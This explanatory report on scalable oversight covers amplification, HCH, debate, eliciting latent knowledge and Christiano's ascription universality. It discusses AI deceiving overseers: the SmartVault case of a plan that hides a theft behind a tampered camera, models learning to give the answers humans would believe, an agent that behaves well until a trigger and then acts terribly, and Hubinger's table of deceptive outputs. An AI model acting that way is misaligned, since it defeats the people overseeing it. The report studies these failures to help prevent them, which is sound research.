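# Whether amplified human overseers can match the predictions of models found by gradient descent

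## What is being asked, and why the answer matters

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems more knowledgeable or capable than themselves. Ordinary training methods often rely on a person to judge whether what a system did was good, which works as long as the person can tell. For cases where the person can't, several proposals provide AI assistants, so that the human and the assistants together form an overseer more capable than any human alone. This overseer has to know at least as much as the system it judges, since a plan can fail because of a fact the overseer missed, and it has to do so without costing much more than the system did. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 over whether any overseer can meet both requirements.

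### How gradient descent finds a predictor

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of them. The parameters start out random, so the outputs are useless at first. Gradient descent improves the parameters in small steps. In each step, the computer feeds the network some examples, such as photographs, and compares the outputs with the right answers to get a single number, the error. It then uses calculus to find which direction to shift each parameter to lower the error, makes those small shifts, and goes on to the next examples. One step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η is a small step size.

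After enough steps, gradient descent often yields a network that predicts very well. In this report, a predictor is a model that gradient descent has found because it predicts its training data well. Nobody wrote the rules it works by. Gradient descent responds only to the error, so it can produce any rule that lowers the error. A good score therefore shows that the predictor has learned something that works, but doesn't show what it has learned.

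Beth Barnes gives a simple example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). Suppose someone trains a network to recognise dog breeds, and every husky in the training photographs is standing on snow. One rule that fits the data is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks rather like a wolf. Another is that a picture with many white pixels in its bottom half shows a husky. Both rules score equally well in training, and Barnes expects that nothing in the way neural networks learn favours the sensible one. The rules give different answers when a husky is photographed on grass. People can spot the mistake by looking at the new photographs, but they can't check predictions this way when no one knows the right answer.

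### Amplification, HCH and debate

Some tasks have results that are easy to check. A program can determine who won a game of Go, and a person can see whether a label fits an image. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point to tasks without such a check, including setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Waiting to see how a transit system turns out takes about ten years per data point. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that drafts a contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that the contract does what the client wanted.

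Amplification makes a human more capable by letting them pass subquestions to AI assistants. For example, a person asked which of two designs for a public transit system is better can offer little more than a snap judgement if they answer immediately. With amplification, they first ask copies of an assistant which design is more useful, which costs more, and what might go wrong with each. These questions are split further. The question about cost becomes questions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and the one about construction leads to a search for comparable projects and what they cost. The person then weighs the answers, which takes value judgements as well as facts, and answers the original question.

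Gradient descent then trains the assistant to give, in one go, the answer that the person and the assistants reached together. The improved assistant replaces the old one, and the process repeats. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger defines Amp(M) as a human answering a question with access to a model M, and describes training as repeatedly making M imitate Amp(M). In the first rounds the assistant is no help. Then it learns to copy the person's simplest answers, which frees the person to handle slightly harder questions, and so on.

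Amplification relies on the assumption that a person who coordinates several copies of an assistant does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues note that even a ten per cent gain gives the assistant something to learn from. They tested the training loop on five puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, using a hand-written program instead of a human to break up the questions. The assistant learned almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the right answers. But there was already a known way to break up these puzzles, and the researchers say the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can do the same for interesting real-world tasks.

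HCH, short for the deliberately circular "Humans Consulting HCH", is what amplification would lead to if every imitation were perfect and the process never stopped. Paul Christiano, who set out the idea in 2016, imagined a person with a machine that answers questions exactly as that person would if they had the machine. The person is therefore consulting a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies. This forms a tree of humans, with the transit question at the top and a small piece of it at each branch. Nobody can build this tree, but it is useful as a target, because if even the ideal tree could not work out what a predictor knows, an imperfect imitation has little hope. Buildable versions cannot be more capable than the model underneath them. Christiano was unsure how they would fare, but he guessed in 2016 that a version made by imitation would probably fall short of that model,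 while one trained to earn a human's approval probably would not.

Debate is another way to get information to the human. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which said the most true and useful things. That system wins and the other loses. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, one system might propose Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it. The first system points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each system raised a fact that helped its case, and a judge who decided before hearing both would have missed something important.

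The judge never sees the full case for either place, such as every fact about beaches and temperatures. The debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments, and the hope is that two strong opponents will choose the line that decides the question. In theory, perfect play lets a judge settle questions far beyond what the judge could work out or check alone. Both depend on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test case by case.

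Recent tests give this some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not rise when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

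*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites measurements from 2025 across four oversight games, including debate. For a fixed gap in strength between overseer and system, debate had the highest success rate, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger. These tests measure whether a judge picks the right answer, which a judge can do without learning everything the debaters know.

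### The vault and the missing diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a concrete example of a fact that an overseer could miss. A diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and moving parts. The machinery is too complicated for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates it. The system is built around a predictor whose only job is to predict what the camera will show next, given what it shows now and a proposed sequence of actions. The system runs many sequences through the predictor. People rate some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the sequence whose video has the best predicted rating.

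A person can follow some of the action sequences, but many are far too complicated. In one of these, a thief may take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond on its pedestal. The predicted video looks fine, so the person approves the sequence.

The predictor has made no mistake here, because its job was to predict what the camera would show, and the camera does show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues argue that in some sense it must also "know" about the tampering, since otherwise it could not have predicted the camera's picture once that picture no longer matched the room. Facts like this, which a predictor uses in its predictions but does not state, are its latent knowledge.

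Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to have many independent sensors, but a clever enough plan could fool all of them, and the owner would keep buying equipment to protect the diamond from the security system itself. Asking the predictor is more promising, but it has the same problem as the husky example. People can train a model to answer questions only where they can check the answers. On those questions, a model that has learned to give the answer a person would believe scores as well as one that answers from its own information. Barnes calls learning to give the answer a person would believe a natural way for training to go wrong.

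### Matching a prediction and knowing what lies behind it

Anyone with a copy of the vault's predictor can match its outputs by running it once and reading off the video. Oversight requires more than this, because an overseer who only runs the predictor learns what the video will show, but not what happens to the diamond or why the video looks as it does.

The overseer also cannot dismiss the predictor's inner workings as guesswork. Christiano makes this point in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), which offers a formal definition of an overseer that is better informed than the computation it oversees. Suppose a computer searches through many programs, keeps one that has predicted well, and runs it on a new image. A simple program may in effect represent the image as containing a curve typical of dogs. A sophisticated one may carry out long deductions about the scene. Either way, the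 program's record of good predictions is a reason to expect it to be right, so the overseer needs to understand what the program implies about the scene.

This is a smaller demand than understanding the predictor completely. Christiano's example is linear regression, which predicts one quantity, such as the price of a house, as a weighted sum of a few others, such as floor area and age. The procedure picks the weights that minimize the total squared error on past sales. Christiano thinks such a model probably contains no knowledge that you lack, although running the procedure is much easier than designing the model by hand. If so, an overseer of the model would have almost nothing to find out. The vault's predictor is different because its forecast depends on a fact about a thief. Much of the disagreement is about how many facts of this sort large predictors contain, and how hard they are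 to extract.

Google DeepMind's plan calls this demand informed oversight. Overseers could rule out a system knowingly causing harm its developers did not intend if they knew everything the system "knew" when it produced an output, and were always right when they endorsed that output. "Knew" here covers any information in the system that shapes the output, including habits from training that the system could not describe, much as a person has biases they are unaware of. It does not cover information the system lacked, so informed oversight has not failed if an AI designs a new compound and neither it nor anyone else foresees that the compound is destructive.

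The wide meaning is a problem for amplification and debate because both work through explanations in words. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concedes that some good decisions may have no such explanation. They may come from statistical patterns in a huge body of data, or from concepts that a learner can pick up through experience but that have no short description in any human language. The paper says that oversight should still take such reasons into account, but it does not explain how to do so.

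### Why the cost matters

The owner of the vault can safely refuse every sequence of actions that no person can follow. The diamond would then be about as secure as a person could make it, but the predictor's extra skill would go unused. More generally, an overseer that approves only plans whose good results it can predict gives up the plans whose good results only the predictor can predict. An overseer might instead recover all the information in the predictor but need a thousand times the computing power to do it.

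Either drawback gives people a reason to pass over a safe method. Christiano and colleagues worry that picking incomprehensible plans by their predicted results could turn out to be very effective. There would then be strong incentives to build systems that do this, and someone might deploy one despite the risk. Irving and colleagues likewise want safe methods to be competitive with unsafe ones. An overseer is competitive if it needs only a little more computation than training the predictor without safety measures.

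The amplification experiments of 2018 give a rough idea of a tolerable overhead. To produce one training answer, Christiano and colleagues called the assistant and a model of the human between three and ten times. They then used each answer about ten times in training, so producing the answers took about as much computation as learning from them, which roughly doubled the computation per question. Most developers could probably accept that. But the extra computation covers only splitting up questions in ways that somebody already knew, not finding out how a trained network arrives at its predictions. The three main views disagree about whether the computation needed for that stays small.

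In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano hopes that a careful Bayesian, who holds beliefs as probabilities and updates them on evidence, can follow any learned model by checking that its assumptions explain the training data, accepting them, and working out what else they imply. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu doubts this because mathematicians have verified most of Srinivasa Ramanujan's results without being able to reproduce the intuition behind them. A reply to Zhu adds that working out how a reasoner like Ramanujan operates could take far more resources than running it. Barnes describes a way to avoid having to do this, where the training process searches from the start for background beliefs that people find plausible and that would let them predict the data well.

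## What it means for an overseer to know everything a model knows

An overseer who had every fact the vault's predictor relies on would know about the thief. This condition is hard to define precisely because a predictor contains no list of facts, only parameters and the calculation they define. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano proposed a definition, calling the property ascription universality. A question-answering system has this property if the beliefs expressed in its answers are better informed than any beliefs one can reasonably attribute to a computation of limited size. He describes the definition as preliminary and hopes that better ones will replace it.

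### Working out what a computation believes

People find the overseer's beliefs by asking it questions. If an amplified human says there are "probably" infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, that counts as the overseer's belief. Christiano notes that this method would miss the beliefs of a native Spanish speaker, or of anyone who answers dishonestly. This matters little here because people can only use what the overseer tells them, so anything it knows but doesn't state doesn't count.

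Asking the predictor questions may not reveal everything it knows, because it may not have been trained to answer them and may leave out the fact that matters. Christiano therefore allows every "reasonable" way of attributing beliefs to a computation. One way is to treat the computation as pursuing a goal and infer from its behavior what it must believe. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves may show that it expects black to win from a certain position. Another way is to look at what the computation's output depends on. Suppose a program returns 1 for the number 113327, which is prime, and would have returned 0 if the number had been composite. Then in some sense the program knows that 113327 is prime. But 113327 could not have been composite, and Christiano isn't sure this idea can be made precise.

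These procedures can disagree. For example, if the chess program is trying to look like a human player, its moves reveal beliefs about people. Christiano doesn't try to decide which beliefs are the real ones, because he requires the overseer's beliefs to be better informed than all of them, including those that come from looking at only one part of the computation.

### When one set of beliefs dominates another

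Even an overseer that knows everything a model knows, and more, will estimate some quantities less accurately, so greater accuracy on every quantity is too strict a test of whether the overseer is better informed. Suppose two forecasters have the same information, except that one also sees dark clouds and raises the chance of rain. If the day stays dry, the forecaster who knew more has the less accurate forecast.

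Christiano instead compares the two from the standpoint of an observer, who in practice is whoever has to decide whether to rely on the overseer. Write E for the observer's expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for those attributed to the predictor. The overseer epistemically dominates the predictor, for this observer, if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. A bounded quantity is one that stays between fixed limits. For example, X could be 1 if the diamond is gone and 0 if it is still there, in which case an estimate of X is just the probability of a theft. E₁ and E₂ are like infinite tables with one estimate for each quantity. Φ is some fact about the two tables, and the vertical bar means "given that". The left side is therefore the observer's own estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer, having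 learned Φ, expects the overseer's estimate to be.

Suppose the observer hears that the overseer puts the probability of a theft at about 0.8 and the predictor puts it at about 0.3. The right side is then about 0.8, because the observer knows the overseer's estimate, and dominance requires the left side to be about 0.8 too. An observer who averages the two estimates and says 0.55 is treating the predictor's estimate as evidence the overseer hasn't taken into account, so for that observer the overseer does not dominate.

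In terms of frequencies, the condition requires the observer to expect a theft in 80 out of every 100 cases where the overseer gives a probability of 0.8 and the predictor gives 0.3. The overseer can still be wrong about any single case. The observer may also learn from the predictor when the overseer's answer isn't available. If the observer sees only the predictor's 0.3, their best estimate is the probability they now expect the overseer to give.

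Defining dominance by trust also keeps lucky guesses from counting against an overseer. A program that prints "heads" may be right about tomorrow's coin toss, but no observer has a reason to prefer its answer to an overseer's probability of 0.5. Christiano points out that two computations could produce identical estimates while an observer trusts only one of them, because one calculated the estimates and the other had them hard-coded.

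### The trouble with private facts

The definition has the awkward consequence that an overseer can pass only if it knows every fact the observer knows, even facts unrelated to the predictor. Suppose the observer tosses a coin, sees heads and tells no one. Let X be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The observer's estimate of X is 1, but the overseer can do no better than 0.5. The two sides of the equation differ, so for this observer the overseer fails to dominate any program, even one that does nothing.

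In the discussion below Christiano's post, a commenter suggested a weaker condition:

E[X | E₁[X]] = E[X | E₁[X], Φ(E₁, E₂)]

This weaker condition requires that once the observer has heard the overseer's estimate of X, further facts about the two tables should not change the observer's mind. It holds in the coin example, since both sides are 1. Christiano replied with a counterexample. Suppose a coin decides which of two large numbers a question is about, and X is 1 if the chosen number is prime. The overseer and the predictor both know that the heads number is prime and the tails number isn't, but they don't know how the coin landed, so the overseer's estimate is 0.5. The observer knows that the question is about the heads number but can't tell whether it is prime. Hearing 0.5 tells the observer only that one of the two numbers is prime. If the observer then learns that the predictor believes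 the heads number is prime, the observer's estimate rises to 1. The condition therefore fails, even though the predictor knew nothing that the overseer didn't.

Christiano accepts that this dependence on the observer limits what anyone can conclude. A debate judged by Alice is universal from his standpoint only if he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. A company's engineers might establish, judging by their own beliefs, that their system serves its users well, but users with different beliefs might disagree.

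The dependence matters more for plans that show the human judge only short, restricted inputs to avoid long, strange ones that might lead to bad behaviour. This restriction also keeps people from using knowledge they can apply only when they see more. An observer with that knowledge would no longer trust the overseer on every question, so the test would need an observer with the same limitation. The test might then show only that someone who knew little chemistry would expect the AI system to do well. Christiano thinks even this should be reassuring, but he finds the conclusion odd and blames the definition for it. He would prefer a definition based directly on justified belief, but he thinks philosophers have not made enough progress on that problem for his purposes.

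### An overseer that grows with the model

No fixed overseer can epistemically dominate every computation, because there is always a larger computation with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore defines universality for a family of overseers A[C], one for each computation C to be overseen. The family is ascription universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C, under any reasonable procedure for ascribing beliefs to C. He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, and compares this to a universal computer, which can run any other computer's program with only a modest slowdown.

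In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, and perfect optimisation makes up for the lack of access to C itself. In a debate with perfect play, for instance, the debaters produce the argument that decides the question without needing any computation to search for it. Christiano hopes that a debate of n rounds dominates any fast computation with n − 1 rounds of alternation, meaning one that settles questions like "is there a move such that, whatever the reply, white wins?" His other main candidate is max-HCH, a version of HCH with perfect optimisation. He aims to show that max-HCH with a budget of kN dominates max-HCH with a budget of N, for some constant k greater than 1. If k is 2, staying ahead of a system takes twice the system's budget. Sceptics doubt that k stays small for real trained networks.

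The practical version replaces perfect optimisation with the limited optimisation real systems can do. To compensate, the overseer may use C as a hint. If C trains a neural network and then runs it, the overseer might read a record of the calculation, consult individual training examples, or share parameters and activations with the network as it trains. Christiano didn't expect a practical version to be universal unless the idealised version behind it was. It would therefore be necessary to show both that the method works with perfect optimisation and that access to C is a good enough substitute for it. He thought that none of the practical designs he listed would be universal without some further mechanism.

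### What universality would buy

The clearest use for dominance is informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that an overseer who trains an agent by rewarding its actions can fail even if it is smarter than the agent, because it may know less about a particular action. For example, an agent asked for an original story might copy one from an obscure book, and the overseer would have to search a library to find the source the agent already knows.

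An overseer that dominates the agent does not have this problem. Let U(a) be how good an action a is by the observer's own values, again within fixed limits. The overseer gives each action a reward equal to its expected utility, E₁[U(a)]. Now suppose the agent chooses a over b because a earns more reward. Let D = U(a) − U(b), the amount by which a is really better. Since a earned more reward, E₁[D] is positive. Take this fact as Φ, and dominance gives

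E[D | E₁[D] > 0] = E[E₁[D] | E₁[D] > 0] > 0

So the observer also expects a to be better than b. This holds even if the observer then learns that the agent expects a to be worse, because dominance allows Φ to include facts about the agent's beliefs. If the agent knew of the tampering in the vault, a dominating overseer would take it into account and give the thief's plan a low score.

The argument assumes that the agent chooses whichever action earns more reward. Training encourages this but doesn't guarantee it in new situations. An agent could behave perfectly until it sees the factors of a number that nobody can yet factor, and then do something terrible. Until then, it may contain no belief about what it will do later, so the overseer may have nothing to find.

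The conclusion is also about what the observer expects, which may be wrong. Christiano grants that an agent will sometimes trick an overseer by acting on an assumption that seems silly but happens to be true. He thinks a subjective guarantee is still enough to remove the original reason for worry, which was an expectation that something would go wrong. People who search through many agents may well find one that gets lucky in this way, so he proposes applying universality to the whole process, including the search.

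### Trusting an expert with a decision

In 2021, the philosopher Kevin Dorst and colleagues defined a closely related condition called total trust. An observer totally trusts an expert if, whenever the observer learns that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t, the observer's own estimate is also at least t. In symbols, E[X | E₁[X] ≥ t] ≥ t for every X and every t. They proved that this holds exactly when the observer would be willing to leave any decision to the expert, assuming the two want the same things.

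In *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, Molinari (2023) proved that an observer totally trusts an expert exactly when they expect the expert to be at least as accurate as themselves on every "strictly proper" measure of inaccuracy. A measure is strictly proper if people expect to do best on it by reporting what they believe. An observer can expect an overseer to be at least as accurate as themselves over all questions taken together, though nobody could ask it to be more accurate on every single question.

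*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that separates total trust from dominance. The world is in state *a* or state *b*, and the observer thinks each equally likely. The agent assigns probability 0.8 to *a* when the state is *a*, and 0.9 to *b* when the state is *b*. The observer can choose between a bet on *a* and a bet on *b*, or leave that choice to the agent. A correct bet wins 1 and an incorrect bet loses 1. The observer expects to gain 0 by choosing alone and 1 by letting the agent choose, because the agent would pick the winning bet in either state.

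This agent nevertheless fails Christiano's equation. It assigns probability 0.8 to a only when the state is a, so an observer who hears 0.8 can be certain of a and should assign it probability 1. Requiring equality therefore rules out an overseer that is too cautious but sensible to rely on. Informed oversight uses only the fact that E₁[D] is positive, so an inequality like the one in total trust would be enough, as long as it still held after the observer learned what the agent believes. Total trust alone doesn't cover that, since it involves only an observer and one expert.

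Herrmann and colleagues also study agents whose values may differ from the observer's. Leaving every decision to such an agent makes sense only under a much stricter condition, which is that the observer, after learning the agent's beliefs and values, would rank the available actions as the agent does. They find that leaving a particular kind of decision to an agent can be reasonable even if its values differ moderately from the observer's, as long as the agent is accurate enough or has better options. Informed oversight also avoids the stricter condition, because the observer trusts the overseer's estimates of the observer's own utility and never has to trust the agent's values.

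Questions about the overseer's own estimates cause a different problem. Let X be 1 if the overseer's estimate of X is below one half, and 0 otherwise. An observer who learns that the estimate is below one half knows that X is 1, and so knows more about X than the overseer does. Christiano anticipated this difficulty. His "nice" properties must be simple to define and "open", which roughly means that someone could confirm them by reading a few entries in the tables to limited precision. These requirements don't rule out this example, because "below one half" is an open property. *Towards formalizing universality* does not settle what the exact condition should be.

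Similar care was necessary for a theorem about logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) shows that such an algorithm treats its own later probabilities as reliable. The theorem uses a test of whether a later probability is above some value, and the test has to switch on gradually because the theorem would be false with a sharp cutoff. A repaired definition of dominance would probably need something similar.

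### What behaviour leaves open

Stuart Armstrong objected to the step that attributes beliefs to the predictor. He had argued earlier that nobody can work out what an agent wants from its behaviour alone, even with a preference for simple explanations, because a strange choice may come from a strange goal or from pursuing an ordinary goal badly. He thinks beliefs have the same problem. A chess program that gives away its queen may believe the sacrifice wins, or it may be trying to lose. On his view, an interpreter has to decide in advance how irrational the program is, and so assigns beliefs to it rather than discovering them.

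Christiano's replies to other commenters contain an answer. He doesn't assume that a computation has one true set of beliefs, so he doesn't need to choose between the interpretations. He is even willing to say that a program for adding numbers has beliefs about what would please God. Such beliefs are easy to dominate because nothing the program does makes them accurate. Beliefs are hard to dominate only when the computation does something that makes them accurate. This answers Armstrong's objection as far as the definition is concerned, because a hundred bad interpretations of the chess program don't make the overseer's task harder, but it doesn't help anyone find the interpretation that matters.

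Recent theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) show how serious that practical problem is. The paper represents an agent's beliefs as a model of what causes what in its environment. An honest answer is the one this model makes most probable, given what the agent can see. The paper considers training that rewards answers an evaluator judges correct. For example, a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and the agent learns to predict the labels. As with the vault, one agent might say whether the code works and another might say what the engineer would think. The two score the same until they meet a fault too subtle for the engineer to see.

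Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on behaviour can guarantee the honest agent, even if every judgement during training is correct. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally copies the evaluator, mistakes included. The proof covers only methods that do not favour some equally capable agents over others, and gradient descent may well do so. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes somewhere outside the training examples. Universality does not rule out such mistakes, since an overseer can dominate an agent and still be wrong where neither of them knows the answer.

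Friedl and colleagues assume in their theorems that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which lets them avoid the question of which ways of attributing beliefs are reasonable. They acknowledge that this assumption leaves out ontology mismatch, where a model's concepts differ from human ones. They ask what it would mean for an agent to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in its picture of the world.

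### Which attributions count as reasonable

Christiano calls the word "reasonable" the biggest source of informality in his definition. As a guide, he suggests that the procedure for attributing beliefs should not itself supply the knowledge. For example, a program that prints "yes" in reply to everything will print "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but anyone who credits it with knowing the theorem has supplied all of the knowledge themselves.

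Christiano gives a harder case, in which a predictor simulates a room atom by atom, with two people, Alice and Bob, inside it. The simulation determines whether Alice is angry with Bob, but only as a pattern in the positions of an enormous number of atoms. If the predictor counts as believing that she is angry, the overseer must be able to find this out. If most of the work is in inferring her anger from the atoms, then perhaps the predictor knows only about atoms. Christiano assumes for the sake of argument that some reasonable procedure does credit the simulation with beliefs about Alice and Bob, which makes the overseer's task harder.

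An idea from Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) could make this less vague. He suggests judging what someone knows by which infinite families of questions they can answer quickly, because a single answer reveals little. A person may know a fast way to multiply any two numbers but not a fast way to factor them. By this standard, the program that prints "yes" knows nothing about mathematics, because it gets every false statement wrong. The simulation would know about Alice's mood if one fixed method could read off the moods of many kinds of people in many kinds of rooms with fairly little computation. Whether it meets this standard depends on how little computation the method must use and which questions belong in the family, and someone would still have to specify both.

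### A search stored as a table

Evan Hubinger's *Nuances with ascription universality* describes a hypothetical case where looking inside a model isn't enough. A system works out how to deceive its programmers, and someone then replaces it with a table that lists the output it would have given for every input. The table takes all the same harmful actions, but it does no reasoning for an inspector to find.

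Although nobody expects a real AI system to be a giant table, Hubinger worries that training can have a similar effect, for instance when one powerful system trains another to imitate it. The planning happens during training, and only its results end up in the new model. He concludes that the definition should also cover the beliefs of whatever helped to produce the model. This broader definition is hard to satisfy, because researchers could learn to read a finished network completely and still be unable to read the process that made it.

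Christiano agreed that the training process is what matters. In his terms, the process that filled in the table can be hard to dominate even though the table itself is easy to dominate. His examples of C already include both the predictor and the search that finds it. The overseer therefore has to keep up with everything that happened over a whole training run, and a competitive overseer must do so using only a little more compute than the run itself.

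Hubinger also describes universality slightly differently, as a property of one system whose stated beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs one could attribute to it. A street lamp that comes on when it gets dark would pass this test but be useless as an overseer. The only belief one could attribute to it is about whether it is dark, and its light shows that belief openly. Hubinger's version therefore captures honesty, while Christiano's captures being better informed than something else. Christiano nonetheless thought Hubinger's was probably the better approach in the long run, although a little harder to use.

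Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, now want methods that estimate some property of a network's behaviour, such as its average error, from its parameters, without running it on sample inputs. This goal doesn't involve beliefs, and people can check such an estimate against the measured value, which they can't do with a claim about everything a network knows. However, the owner of the vault couldn't learn from an average error whether the diamond is still there.

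## The view that a careful Bayesian can follow any learned model

Most people who rely on a learned model do so because of its track record. Christiano's case for universality, sketched in *Towards formalizing universality*, also starts from the track record. An overseer that can see both a program and its record accepts whatever best explains the record and works out what else follows. The overseer doesn't have to come up with the program's ideas, because training has already produced them. Zhu doubted that people could reproduce an intuition like Ramanujan's, but on Christiano's view they would only have to examine one that already exists as a program and decide what it gives them reason to believe.

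Bayes' rule tells the overseer how to decide. For two hypotheses H and K and some data D,

P(H | D) / P(K | D) = [P(H) / P(K)] × [P(D | H) / P(D | K)]

The left side is the odds of H against K after seeing the data. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, meaning the odds before seeing the data, and the second is how many times more probable the data are under H than under K.

Christiano uses HCH as the overseer. In his first three cases, a computer searches through programs until it finds one, f, that correctly answers a set of historical questions, then uses f to answer new ones. The cases differ in how f works.

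### A program that deduces

Suppose f reaches its answers by a short chain of deductions. The chain starts from the facts of the situation and some axioms, such as the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. Every statement in the chain counts as one of f's beliefs.

The overseer can work through the same deductions for the historical questions and calculate how probable the axioms make the recorded answers. Suppose the axioms imply that Bob is bluffing in 80% of the hands where he twitches, while a sceptic says 50%. In 60 such hands, Bob bluffed in 48. This record is about 105,000 times more probable on the axioms than on the sceptic's view. An overseer that began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the axioms would end up at about 105 to 1 in favour.

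The overseer can now use the axioms to answer questions whose answers nobody has recorded. If Bob twitches while explaining where some missing money went, f's axioms imply that he is probably lying, and the overseer reaches the same conclusion by the same steps. The owner of the vault needs this kind of information, and the training answers support the axioms that imply it.

This case is easy because the axioms are about things people already have words for. Christiano notes that a program could also make deductions using concepts foreign to people. If it did, the overseer would have the same extra work as in his next case.

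### A program that simulates physics

Here f sets up a physical situation, applies rules for how it changes from moment to moment, and reads the answer off the final state. The overseer can again work out how probable the historical answers are if the rules are accurate, and so come to believe the rules. The rules are about atoms, though, so an overseer that believes them knows where every atom in the simulated room with Alice and Bob will go, but doesn't yet know whether Alice is angry.

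To find out, it needs a bridging hypothesis, a proposed match between parts of a model's internal calculation and facts that humans can name. Here, the hypothesis would match Alice to particular atoms, her words to particular vibrations of the air, and her anger to particular patterns in her brain.

Christiano describes two sources of evidence for a bridge. First, the bridge may explain facts that the physics alone does not, such as a transcript of what Alice said. Second, the things it picks out may behave the way the overseer knows such things behave. If a certain cluster of atoms is Alice, it should stay in one piece, leave through the door rather than the wall, and make sounds when Bob asks it a question. Most wrong bridges would fail these tests almost immediately.

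The vault's owner could use a bridge in the same way. Suppose the bridge labels one part of the predictor's calculation as the diamond's position. The label gains support if that position changes smoothly and agrees with the scales under the pedestal. If the labelled position then leaves the building under some plan but the predicted video stays the same, the owner has found the theft.

Someone still has to find the translation from atoms to people, and Christiano hopes that this search isn't much harder than the search that found the physics. That earlier search selected the physics because it helped to explain facts about people and objects, so f must already contain part of the translation.

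### A program that works for no stated reason

Christiano's third case represents methods that people would find alien. Each day, f fills in a square matrix, A, to forecast whether the stock market will rise. Row i and column i both correspond to a statement X(i), which equals 1 if true and 0 if false. X(0) is the statement that the market will rise today. The entry A(i, j) serves as E[X(i)X(j)], the probability that X(i) and X(j) are both true. The top-left entry, A(0, 0), is therefore the probability that the market will rise, and f outputs it as its forecast.

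Nothing in f says what the rows mean. It simply imposes constraints that any table of such probabilities would satisfy:

- If the day's news shows that X(i) is true, then A(i, j) = A(j, j). For instance, once the central bank has cut interest rates, the chance of "rates cut and market up" is just the chance of "market up".
- If X(i) and X(j) together imply X(k), then A(i, j) ≤ A(i, k).
- For any numbers a, b and so on, the average of (aX(1) + bX(2) + …)² cannot be negative, because squares never are. Mathematicians call a matrix that meets this condition positive semidefinite.

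Many matrices satisfy all the constraints, and f returns the one with the largest log determinant, a single number calculated from the whole matrix. Roughly, this choice adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the constraints.

Christiano chose this method partly because there is an argument for why it should give accurate beliefs. But he doesn't think the overseer can count on having that argument, because finding it could be much harder than finding f, and a version people could understand might be much longer than f itself. He also doubts that every good way of reasoning has a clean argument behind it. If the overseer doesn't have an argument for f, either because it hasn't found one or because none exists, it has to learn from the record whether to trust f.

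A careful Bayesian can easily learn that f forecasts the market well. Learning what the rest of the matrix represents is harder. One row might correspond to the statement that a large bank will fail this month. The market forecast may depend on that row, but the row has no label, and the record contains no forecasts of bank failures.

A bridge would match each row to the statement it stands for. The overseer has reason to look for one because "f makes good predictions" is a complicated claim. Stating it means describing f, including a long list of constraints that look arbitrary. With the right bridge, the constraints become things the overseer already knows about banks and interest rates, so it no longer has to list them.

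The overseer can then explain f's success in two ways. The first is coincidence, where f turns known facts into constraints and picks the matrix with the largest log determinant, and the result happens to predict the market. The second is a real pattern, where the world tends to be the way that matrices with larger log determinants describe it. The second explanation uses a single claim to account for both why f's calculation fits what people know and why its forecasts come true, while the first needs a separate claim for each.

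A simpler example shows why one claim that explains two facts should be preferred to two separate claims. A visitor to a town finds a sheet of paper covered in lines. The lines match the streets she has walked, and the shortest route along the lines has always been the shortest walk. The claim "this is a map of the town" explains both facts. It also gives her a reason to trust the lines for streets she has never seen, just as the real-pattern explanation gives the overseer a reason to believe the row about the bank.

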